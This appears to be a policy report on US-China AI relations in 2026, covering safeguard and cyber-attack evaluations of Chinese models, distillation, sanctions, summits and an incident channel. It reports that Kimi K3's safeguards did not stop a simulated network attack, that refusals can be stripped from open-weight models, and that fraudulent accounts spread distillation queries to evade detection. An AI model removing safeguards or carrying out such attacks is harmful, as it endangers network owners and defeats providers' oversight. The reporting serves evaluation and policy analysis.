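In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but used the American models through their commercial services, which may include extra filters. This is a fair test of what a malicious user could get from each model, since anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it without filters, but a less fair test of Z.ai's conduct, because the company may filter its own service. CAISI also warned that users can remove refusals from any open-weight model, so its results understate the risk of misuse.

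The same month, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's latest model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the results. Kimi K3 and American models each attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, which made the task easier than a real attack.

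These results support part of the American charge. Some leading Chinese models help with dangerous work that American services more often block, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. However, the models most capable of hacking were American, and American companies also publish open weights.

In August Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Registration lets a company cut off a customer who misuses the model, an option Z.ai permanently gave up when it released the weights after two weeks.

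### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The developer collects prompts that exercise the desired skill, such as fixing faulty code, runs them through the teacher, and then adjusts the student in many small steps to make its outputs more like the teacher's.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, the usual training target is a number called the loss, which is zero when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they diverge:

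Loss = sum over all possible tokens of: teacher's probability × ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and there are only three possible continuations.

| Next word | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Sydney | 8% | 40% | 15% |
| Melbourne | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Loss | | 0.37 | 0.04 |

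The student learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. Such details contain a lot of information about the teacher, which is one reason the method is efficient.

A company that copies a rival's closed model usually gets only text, so it sees the word "Canberra" but not the teacher's 90 percent probability for it. The loss is then −ln(student's probability for the word the teacher wrote), which falls from 0.69 to 0.22 in this example. A single answer gives no information about the probabilities of Sydney or Melbourne. Over many answers to the same prompt, however, the teacher's less likely words appear roughly in proportion to their probabilities, and training on them moves the student towards those probabilities. Copying from text alone therefore tends to require many more queries.

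The teacher model can also write out the reasoning behind an answer, create practice tasks or grade the student model's attempts. A student trained on those grades may never imitate the teacher's words, so "copying" only loosely describes some of what Anthropic alleged.

### Anthropic's figures

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges for each company.

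| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |

DeepSeek, the company American officials have criticised most, accounted for less than 1 percent of the total.

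Copying on this scale is hard to tell from ordinary use because each query can look harmless. Anthropic cites a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. But a business testing its own product or sorting documents may also send thousands of nearly identical prompts.

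Spreading the activity across many accounts also hid its scale. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account, which is unremarkable for a busy programmer. According to Anthropic, resellers ran many of the accounts and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

Anthropic therefore relied on evidence about the accounts as well as the prompts. It cited shared payment methods, coordinated timing and technical records that it said matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it. Anthropic said other companies had seen the same activity in some cases.

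Anthropic's accusation is fairly detailed for a public one, but the company did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders must again take its word for who was responsible.

Anthropic also said the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. That claim needs more evidence, because Anthropic counted exchanges but did not measure how much they improved anyone's model. The claim also supported Anthropic's longstanding case for export controls, because it implied that Chinese progress did not show that the controls had failed.

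Anthropic also argued that models made this way were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, since a model trained only on Claude's answers about coding would have few examples of Claude refusing a request. But developers can add their own safeguards to a copied model, or neglect them in a model built without copying. Testing the finished model is a much better way to judge its danger than investigating where its training data came from.

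### From a company's complaint to a government charge

While Anthropic's complaint concerned its own product, Kratsios's memorandum of 23 April made "industrial-scale" distillation a White House charge, mostly against unnamed entities in China. The next day, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American claims "utterly groundless" and urged Washington to stop "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In July, senior American officials threatened sanctions, and China's Commerce Ministry responded by accusing the United States of AI hegemony.

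In early September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "aggressive, malicious" distillation on an industrial scale. The agencies may have their own evidence, since Alibaba was not among the companies Anthropic had accused in February. But an advisory is a warning to companies and does not have to meet a court's standard of proof.

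On 9 September, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026). In Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), she said she had not read the specific reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and openness. A spokesperson also dismissed the charge in the Claude espionage case without having studied it.

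### Testing Beijing's reply

The Commerce Ministry made a fuller case in July and September. According to Xinhua, it said distillation was common and "essentially a neutral technical means" by which models learn from each other. It also complained of double standards, saying that American companies distil Chinese models too. It cited the appeal by nearly 200 American start-ups and said some large multinationals also wanted American companies to be free to use Chinese models.

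Distillation is common, and even Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate". But the ministry's published replies did not address the alleged false accounts.

American companies may well distil Chinese models, but doing so with permission is different from distilling a model whose owner has forbidden it. They usually don't need to deceive anyone, because the developers have published the models for others to use. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify it with almost no restrictions.

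The charge of double standards is stronger when it concerns training data. American developers trained their models on enormous amounts of writing without the writers' agreement, and now object when others train on those models' outputs. Fortune (2026) questioned in February where theft ends and normal industry practice begins. American companies' past conduct makes their appeal to property rights less convincing, though it does not excuse the use of fake accounts.

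The start-ups' appeal is evidence that cutting off Chinese models would hurt some American businesses. Those businesses benefit from free models, so their opposition is unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether any Chinese company copied Claude. It is more relevant to the choice of remedy, because Washington could punish the use of false accounts without depriving American companies of useful software.

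CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap somewhat weakens the ministry's point about close release dates. But a gap of that size does not show whether copying took place, because companies that copied American models and capable competitors with fewer chips would both tend to trail those models by a few months.

Even if Anthropic's facts are right, the legal charge is uncertain. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the activity it described broke its rules. That is a breach of contract, which is usually a matter for a private lawsuit. When a Chinese developer went through a reseller, the reseller may be the one that broke the contract.

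Theft is harder to prove. Trade secret law protects only information that is kept secret, and Anthropic sells Claude's answers to millions of people. American law generally allows companies to reverse engineer a rival's product but not to obtain the rival's secrets by misrepresentation. A court might therefore care more about the false accounts, and about Moonshot's alleged attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, than about distillation itself.

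### Anthropic's chief executive and the Foreign Ministry

On 12 September, a few days after the advisory, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world and said the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded to these charges, although they came from a company rather than the US government.

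Guo said at a press conference on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Trump did not adopt Amodei's position either: on 13 September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down calls to slow AI development.

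Anthropic's commercial interest in chip controls does not explain the whole essay, because a global slowdown would restrict Anthropic too. Amodei wrote that such a slowdown "will require cooperation with China", which he described as having by far the most advanced AI of any autocracy.

Guo did not answer the claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. But Beijing has a reasonable objection to Amodei's combination of proposals. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised it by asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington sought it while restricting China's access to compute. China would be agreeing to slow down while the United States kept its lead.

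### The October measures

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities for benefiting from the theft of AI trade secrets. The case concerned Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a federal jury had convicted in January of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. It had nothing to do with distillation, although the sanctions followed officials' threats in July to punish that practice.

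Prosecutors showed that Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still working for Google, he founded a company in Shanghai and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government. The application suggests he hoped for official support, but it does not suggest that Chinese officials ordered the theft.

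This is a much clearer case of theft than distillation is, because Ding took files that Google kept secret, and a jury examined the evidence. The case against his investors is weaker. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists Ding's company, the Beijing venture capital firm MiraclePlus and three related partnerships. MiraclePlus gave Ding's company seed money in return for a stake, after he advertised his experience with Google's internal technology. That should have prompted questions, but it does not prove that the firm knew about the stolen files.

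The penalties on MiraclePlus's first fund freeze any of its property under American control and ban transactions other than importing goods, according to the Treasury notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026).

Also on 19 October, the Department of Homeland Security made public an order banning DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had issued it on 24 July under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that agencies must remove and stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed with its technology. The order does not cover national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions.

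The department did not specify the threats behind the ban, according to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), which relayed a BBC report. CAISI's tests would justify caution about using DeepSeek's older models as agents, and the app's transfer of data to China is a good reason to keep it off government computers. Neither concern fully explains a ban that also covers American products using DeepSeek's models on American servers. The order also does not mention Z.ai or Moonshot, although CAISI had found that their models would help build cyberattacks.

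China's Commerce Ministry objected to both measures on 20 October, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It described the order as a ban on AI from "Chinese companies", though the order is narrower than that, and accused Washington of discrimination and of overstretching national security. It said the sanctions were over a "so-called" theft of trade secrets, despite Ding's conviction. It urged Washington to make good use of the two governments' AI dialogue.

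China's complaint about discrimination is weak because its own government does not let companies offer the public an unregistered chatbot, and because governments are entitled to choose their own software. The ministry had a stronger case on national security, because the department had not said what the danger was. If the department had published the main risks and the tests behind them, DeepSeek could have fixed the faults or disputed the findings.

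## May to December 2026: AI talks and new restrictions

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. During those months their governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI, held one session and promised to warn each other about AI incidents. The United States still imposed sanctions, banned DeepSeek from its civilian agencies and tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China protested each time, but the summits went ahead.

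### The Beijing summit in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to a new model, Mythos, because of its hacking abilities, and this made AI more urgent for both governments. Lizzi Lee, writing in DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, says Beijing at first suspected that Mythos was American hype or an excuse to deny China access. It then began to worry that American companies could keep such systems from China while Chinese telecommunications and logistics networks remained exposed to attack.

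During the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Trump gave less detail, telling reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). When asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time."

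The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May covers Iran, North Korea, aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. China announced the dialogue two days later, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed on talks between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue.

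The two governments agreed in May to hold talks, but The Next Web reported that no schedule, working group or signed text had emerged. Bessent described the purpose of the talks as practical steps against dangerous users, whereas Guo spoke of developing and governing AI for the benefit of the whole world. Even so, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* called the agreement a promise to end a two-year freeze in direct government talks on AI safety.

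People in each country claimed that the other country wanted talks because it was losing. Bessent said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. In July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reported. Lee's account partly supports Bessent's claim, since Mythos was an American model that China could not match. But a government can also want talks because it fears accidents, whoever is ahead.

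Semafor reported that American opinion on the dialogue did not divide neatly by party. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former State Department officer, was open to the dialogue but wanted to see the details. Others thought it could backfire.

### The New York session in September

On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials were planning the first AI talks under Trump. Six days later, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of AI hegemony for threatening sanctions. The talks still took place on 20 September.

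The AI talks took place at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, as part of trade negotiations. Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that amounted to national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate, well short of a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment. Stanciuc noted that reopening those controls had been Beijing's most consistent aim.

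The Chinese account left out the American proposal. The official readout in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and listed AI among the subjects. Four days later, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, because officials from the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024.

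After the May summit, CFR observed that the new US-China trade board left AI and advanced chips "outside the room". By September the wider trade talks included AI but not chips. Including AI in these talks helped because Bessent and He were senior enough to settle a proposal within days. But they are economic officials, and an incident channel also needs people who can recognise an AI incident and explain it. Holding AI talks within trade negotiations also exposes them to trade disputes. The tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the presidents extended it by only two months.

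### What the presidents agreed in Washington

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, both governments published lists of results that included the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The commitments matched almost word for word, unlike in May. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

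| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreed name for the technology | "Super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

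The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese list used "AI" throughout. In November, the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting again used "AI" for Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" only in its summary of Trump's. Neither text contains any sign that Beijing adopted the new name.

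This could cause practical problems, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses its version of the term for all AI. An American official warned about an ordinary hacking agent should have no doubt that it counts as an "SI incident". The two governments could avoid the problem by defining the incidents themselves.

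By early December there was no public evidence that the AI incident channel agreed by the United States and China was working. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Neither government had announced who would staff the channel, how serious an event must be to be reported or how quickly each side must report it. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials may have settled some of this privately.

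A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how much detail is missing. The two countries promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. They specified which launches counted and what information to send, including the launch area and the planned area of impact. AI incidents are harder to define, and accidents can't be announced in advance, but the United States and China could still agree on examples of incidents to report, contacts and deadlines.

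Under Bessent's New York proposal, officials might have decided that the break-in at Hugging Face was not a national security event and sent no warning, because the victim was an American company and OpenAI reported no compromised customer data. Yet the same agents could have reached a Chinese network next. A useful threshold for warnings would therefore depend on what a system can do and whether its developer has lost control of it, as well as on the damage so far.

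A channel also fails if one side refuses to answer, as China's defence ministry did in February 2023 when the American defence secretary called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum might help if one country mistook an AI accident for an attack. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make stability more durable, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

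### Trump's reluctance to add guardrails

On the morning of 24 September, before his meeting with Xi, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a major topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted Trump's public rejection of guardrails with Bessent's proposal for a notification system.

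Trump's claim about China's position is doubtful. China already makes companies register public chatbots, and in July Xi had called for laws, monitoring and emergency response. Neither Xi's remarks that day nor China's list of results endorsed leaving things as they were. Xi's remark about human control did not directly contradict Trump, however, since a government can favour human control without wanting new rules.

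Trump's reluctance probably limited what the dialogue could cover. The September agreement commits the governments to exchange views and warn each other. It doesn't restrict what either country may build or use, or impose any duties on their companies. Stan reported that Kratsios defended this narrow scope after the summit, writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

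It is harder to show that Trump blocked anything in particular. China did not publish a proposal for stricter limits that Washington then refused, and Bessent's proposal in New York was modest. Bessent's plans became somewhat more ambitious in November, when he said the two sides expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be closer to real safety cooperation, although each government could still ignore what it learned.

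At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei proposed that countries begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments and finally build a global alert system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Trump and Xi adopted an alert system between their two countries, but not the ban or the verification.

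### The November rule on renting chips

On 16 November the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on remote access to advanced American chips, aimed at Chinese companies that rent them abroad. Without bringing any chips into China, such a company could send its data and code to a server in, say, Malaysia, train a model there and download the finished parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and can be downloaded in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second.

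The new rule requires exporters to get American licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Department cited a high risk that chips would reach China illegally through those countries. A day earlier, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that nine governments, including the United States, had agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China.

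Two Chinese ministries protested against the rule on 17 November. Guo, speaking for the Foreign Ministry, called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and again accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security. The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry did not name any countermeasures and asked Washington to return to settling differences through consultation.

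Beijing did not say which part of the consensus it meant. Paul Triolo, writing in the DigiChina forum, says that Trump and Xi agreed in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 that each government would avoid steps the other saw as major escalations, especially new controls on chips or rare earths. A new chip rule is hard to reconcile with that pledge. But Triolo also thought that the Beijing summit had failed to reaffirm it, and the pledge is easy to dispute because it depends on what the other side sees as a major escalation.

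The complaint about third countries has more substance. A data centre in Jakarta or São Paulo may need Washington's permission to buy chips even if it has no Chinese customers. Indonesia and Brazil are members of WAICO, the AI organisation China founded in July, so Beijing can cite both when it argues that American controls hold back developing countries. Washington can fairly answer that controls on chips achieve little if Chinese companies can rent the same chips elsewhere. But renting was largely a legal loophole, so it does not show that Chinese companies did anything wrong.

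### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, despite the new chip rule. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, something he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power.

Several news reports said that the presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to Trump's NBC interview that day, in which he reportedly said that both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. His exact words are uncertain because BigGo Finance seems to have translated the interview back into English. For example, it quotes him as saying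 that China has "limitless demand" for farm goods, where Ng has "insatiable appetite". The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in China's readout, and neither government is known to have published an official text containing it. The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of super intelligence.

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

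These statements describe different commitments. If humans must take part in any military decision, neither country could use a drone that selects and attacks a target by itself. If the commitment covers only the launch of a major operation, a general could approve a campaign and then let software choose the targets. Bessent did not say which version the presidents had accepted. Even the narrower version would go beyond the two countries' 2024 agreement in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

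The Chinese readout does not confirm Bessent's account. According to the text that Xiong (2026) published in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account, but Xi had used nearly the same words about AI in general in July and September, and the readout does not mention military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

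At Lima both governments published nearly the same sentence, but after Shenzhen only an American official described the military commitment, in a television interview. Bessent may well be right about what Xi said. China's Defence Ministry had criticised the United States in March over giving algorithms power over life and death, so the commitment would suit Beijing. Until China confirms it, other countries should treat it as an American report of a conversation.

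It is also unclear whether the November AI session took place. Both governments had promised another exchange that month, and Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate AI session. The White House might count the presidents' conversation, since its text promised only an "exchange" by November, and The Korea Times had taken this to mean the Shenzhen summit. But the presidents had an hour for a long agenda, and AI's share of it is a poor substitute for a meeting of officials who could define what counts as an incident or compare ways of testing models.

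### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

Roytburg described looser chip controls as one of Xi's main requests in Washington. The request revived the idea of trading chips for safety commitments, which Washington had rejected in 2024, according to the Carnegie researcher Singer.

Supporters of keeping or tightening the controls argue that they give the United States bargaining power. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He proposes a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure on export controls", which he considers the only way to change Beijing's calculations. Bessent reasons similarly when he claims that the American lead brought China to the table. If they are right, selling more chips would give China less reason to talk.

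Triolo draws a different lesson from Mythos, arguing that both countries have overused their control of supply chains and that each new restriction invites retaliation. He wants crisis channels and joint defensive work, and suggests that Washington consider giving China some access to advanced models for protecting critical infrastructure. This could benefit Americans too, since attacks on Chinese networks can spread to other countries. But a model that finds weaknesses in a power grid can help attackers as well as defenders, so American officials would need strong safeguards before sharing one.

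Some countries outside the dispute also distrust restrictions imposed in the name of safety. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that such measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO and close to China, but many developing countries share the worry.

An explicit trade of chips for safety promises would carry a serious risk for the United States, which could not take back delivered chips if China quietly abandoned its promise. Neither government has a way to check what the other's developers do. The trade would also give Beijing a reason to hold back safety measures that it should want anyway, in the hope of exchanging them for something later. A small exchange in stages would be safer, but it would still need some form of verification.

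The recent history of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, suggests that China may also want American chips less than people in this debate assume. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to Chinese customers. Nvidia lists the chip at about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance of about 15,800 (989 × 16). That is more than three times the threshold the Biden administration set in 2022 and nearly seven times the H20's score.

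The Next Web reported in May that Washington had cleared ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, but that a US-headquartered organisation had to verify each shipment and sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's domestic sales. Beijing was holding up the purchases at the time. Lee explains that China's leading AI companies wanted the chips, but security officials feared greater dependence on the United States. In November Bessent said there was still a "paucity of orders", although the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence.

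So Washington loosened an important control without asking for a safety promise, and Beijing largely declined the offer. This weakens the argument that talks cannot progress until the United States sells more chips, though Beijing may care more about newer chips, chip-making equipment or the principle of equal treatment. It is also a problem for McGuire's position, because if China is willing to do without the H200 in order to build its own industry, more pressure may speed up that effort instead of making Beijing more cooperative.

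Greer kept chips out of the safety talks in September. That seems reasonable for subjects on which both countries already gain, such as warnings about escaped agents, which neither needs a reward to receive. More demanding commitments will be harder to separate from chips. If Washington asks China to slow down its frontier models, Beijing will ask whether the chip controls would leave it permanently behind.

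### How far the charges disrupted the talks

No public accusation in these months is known to have cancelled a scheduled meeting, although several came shortly before one.

| Month in 2026 | Talks | Charges and restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| May | Beijing summit and agreement to start a dialogue | |
| July | Reports of a September session | American threats of sanctions; Chinese charge of AI hegemony |
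| September | New York session; Washington summit and incident channel | American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of malicious distillation |
| October | | Sanctions over stolen trade secrets; DeepSeek ban becomes public |
| November | Shenzhen summit | Rule on remote access to chips; two Chinese protests |

The dispute may have had little to do with the four-month gap between the agreement in Beijing and the first session, since both governments seem to have timed their AI talks to fit the presidents' summits. It is more likely to have delayed the missing November session, which was due soon after the chip rule. But neither government has blamed the rule, and the planning may simply have been slow.

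The talks may also have restrained some of the accusations, as with the Commerce Department's delay in listing DeepSeek. The Department of Homeland Security's order against the company, which the department published only after Xi had gone home, may be another example. Nobody has shown that diplomacy explains that timing, though, and the November rule shows that Washington did not always avoid acting at diplomatically sensitive times.

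Beijing also kept its protests separate from the talks. When the Commerce Ministry objected to the October measures, it urged Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue. In one interview, Bessent praised the agreement on military AI but called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that people were using them in cyberattacks.

The policies behind the accusations affected the talks more clearly than the accusations themselves did. Washington's decision to exclude export controls narrowed the September agenda, and its opposition to international regulation discouraged any agreement on binding limits. The public record cannot show whether officials shared less in private, or proposed less, because they distrusted each other. The incident channel still has no published rules. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when the tariff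 truce will have less than a month left.

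## What research says about accusations and cooperation

The talks of 2024 and 2026 show that the two governments can cooperate while accusing each other, but not whether they would have agreed to more with fewer accusations. Political scientists have studied similar questions for decades, mostly about nuclear weapons and human rights, and some have run experiments on Chinese and American citizens. Their work gives some reasons to worry about accusations, but the measured effects are small and hardly any of the experiments concern AI.

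An accusation could lower trust on both sides. When American officials call China reckless with AI, Americans may expect less restraint from China, and Chinese officials may suspect that the United States is preparing for a confrontation. Accusations could also make compromise harder to defend at home, since an administration that calls Chinese models dangerous will have trouble explaining why it trusts Chinese promises. Officials or companies that want bigger budgets or fewer rules can also cite the rival's bad conduct as a reason to race.

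Accusations could also do some good, because a government or company may correct a fault to protect its reputation. By publishing its tests, CAISI at least told DeepSeek what its faults were. Or accusations may change very little, because both governments have made so many that officials have learned to discount them.

### Spirals of mistrust

The American political scientist Robert Jervis described how rivals can become enemies by accident in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). A state that arms out of fear knows it has no plan to attack, and it assumes its rival knows this too. When the rival arms in response, the state sees no innocent explanation and decides the rival must be hostile. It then arms further, and the rival reasons in the same way.

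The dispute over chips and minerals fits this pattern fairly well. American officials described their chip controls as defensive. Beijing called them containment and restricted mineral exports, which gave Americans a new reason to distrust China. Accusations can speed up such a spiral by encouraging each side to see whatever its rival does as irresponsible, when the rival may only be frightened.

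Chinese scholars have applied this argument to AI. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that governments may increasingly mistake technical failures for hostile acts. Dong Ting, a contributor, writes that where trust is low, people assume the worst about anything unclear, and that AI "collapses the time between suspicion and conviction". The first days after the Hugging Face break-in were an example of this. The collection is less balanced about remedies. Xiao asks Washington, but not Beijing, to change its mindset, although a spiral involves both sides.

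Jervis did not think every rivalry was a spiral. If a rival wants to expand, concessions may encourage it, and firmness is the better policy. But firmness makes a spiral worse, so a government has to judge its rival's aims before choosing between firmness and conciliation. Much of the American debate about China and AI is a disagreement over China's aims. McGuire, who argues for "maximum pressure", assumes that Beijing will exploit goodwill, while Triolo, who warns that restrictions invite retaliation, assumes something closer to a spiral.

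### Cheap talk and costly signals

James Fearon, another American political scientist, argued in the 1990s that words alone are poor evidence of a government's peaceful intentions, because a government with bad intentions can say the same things. A signal is more believable if it involves a sacrifice. The government can make the sacrifice immediately, for example by moving troops, or risk one later by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.

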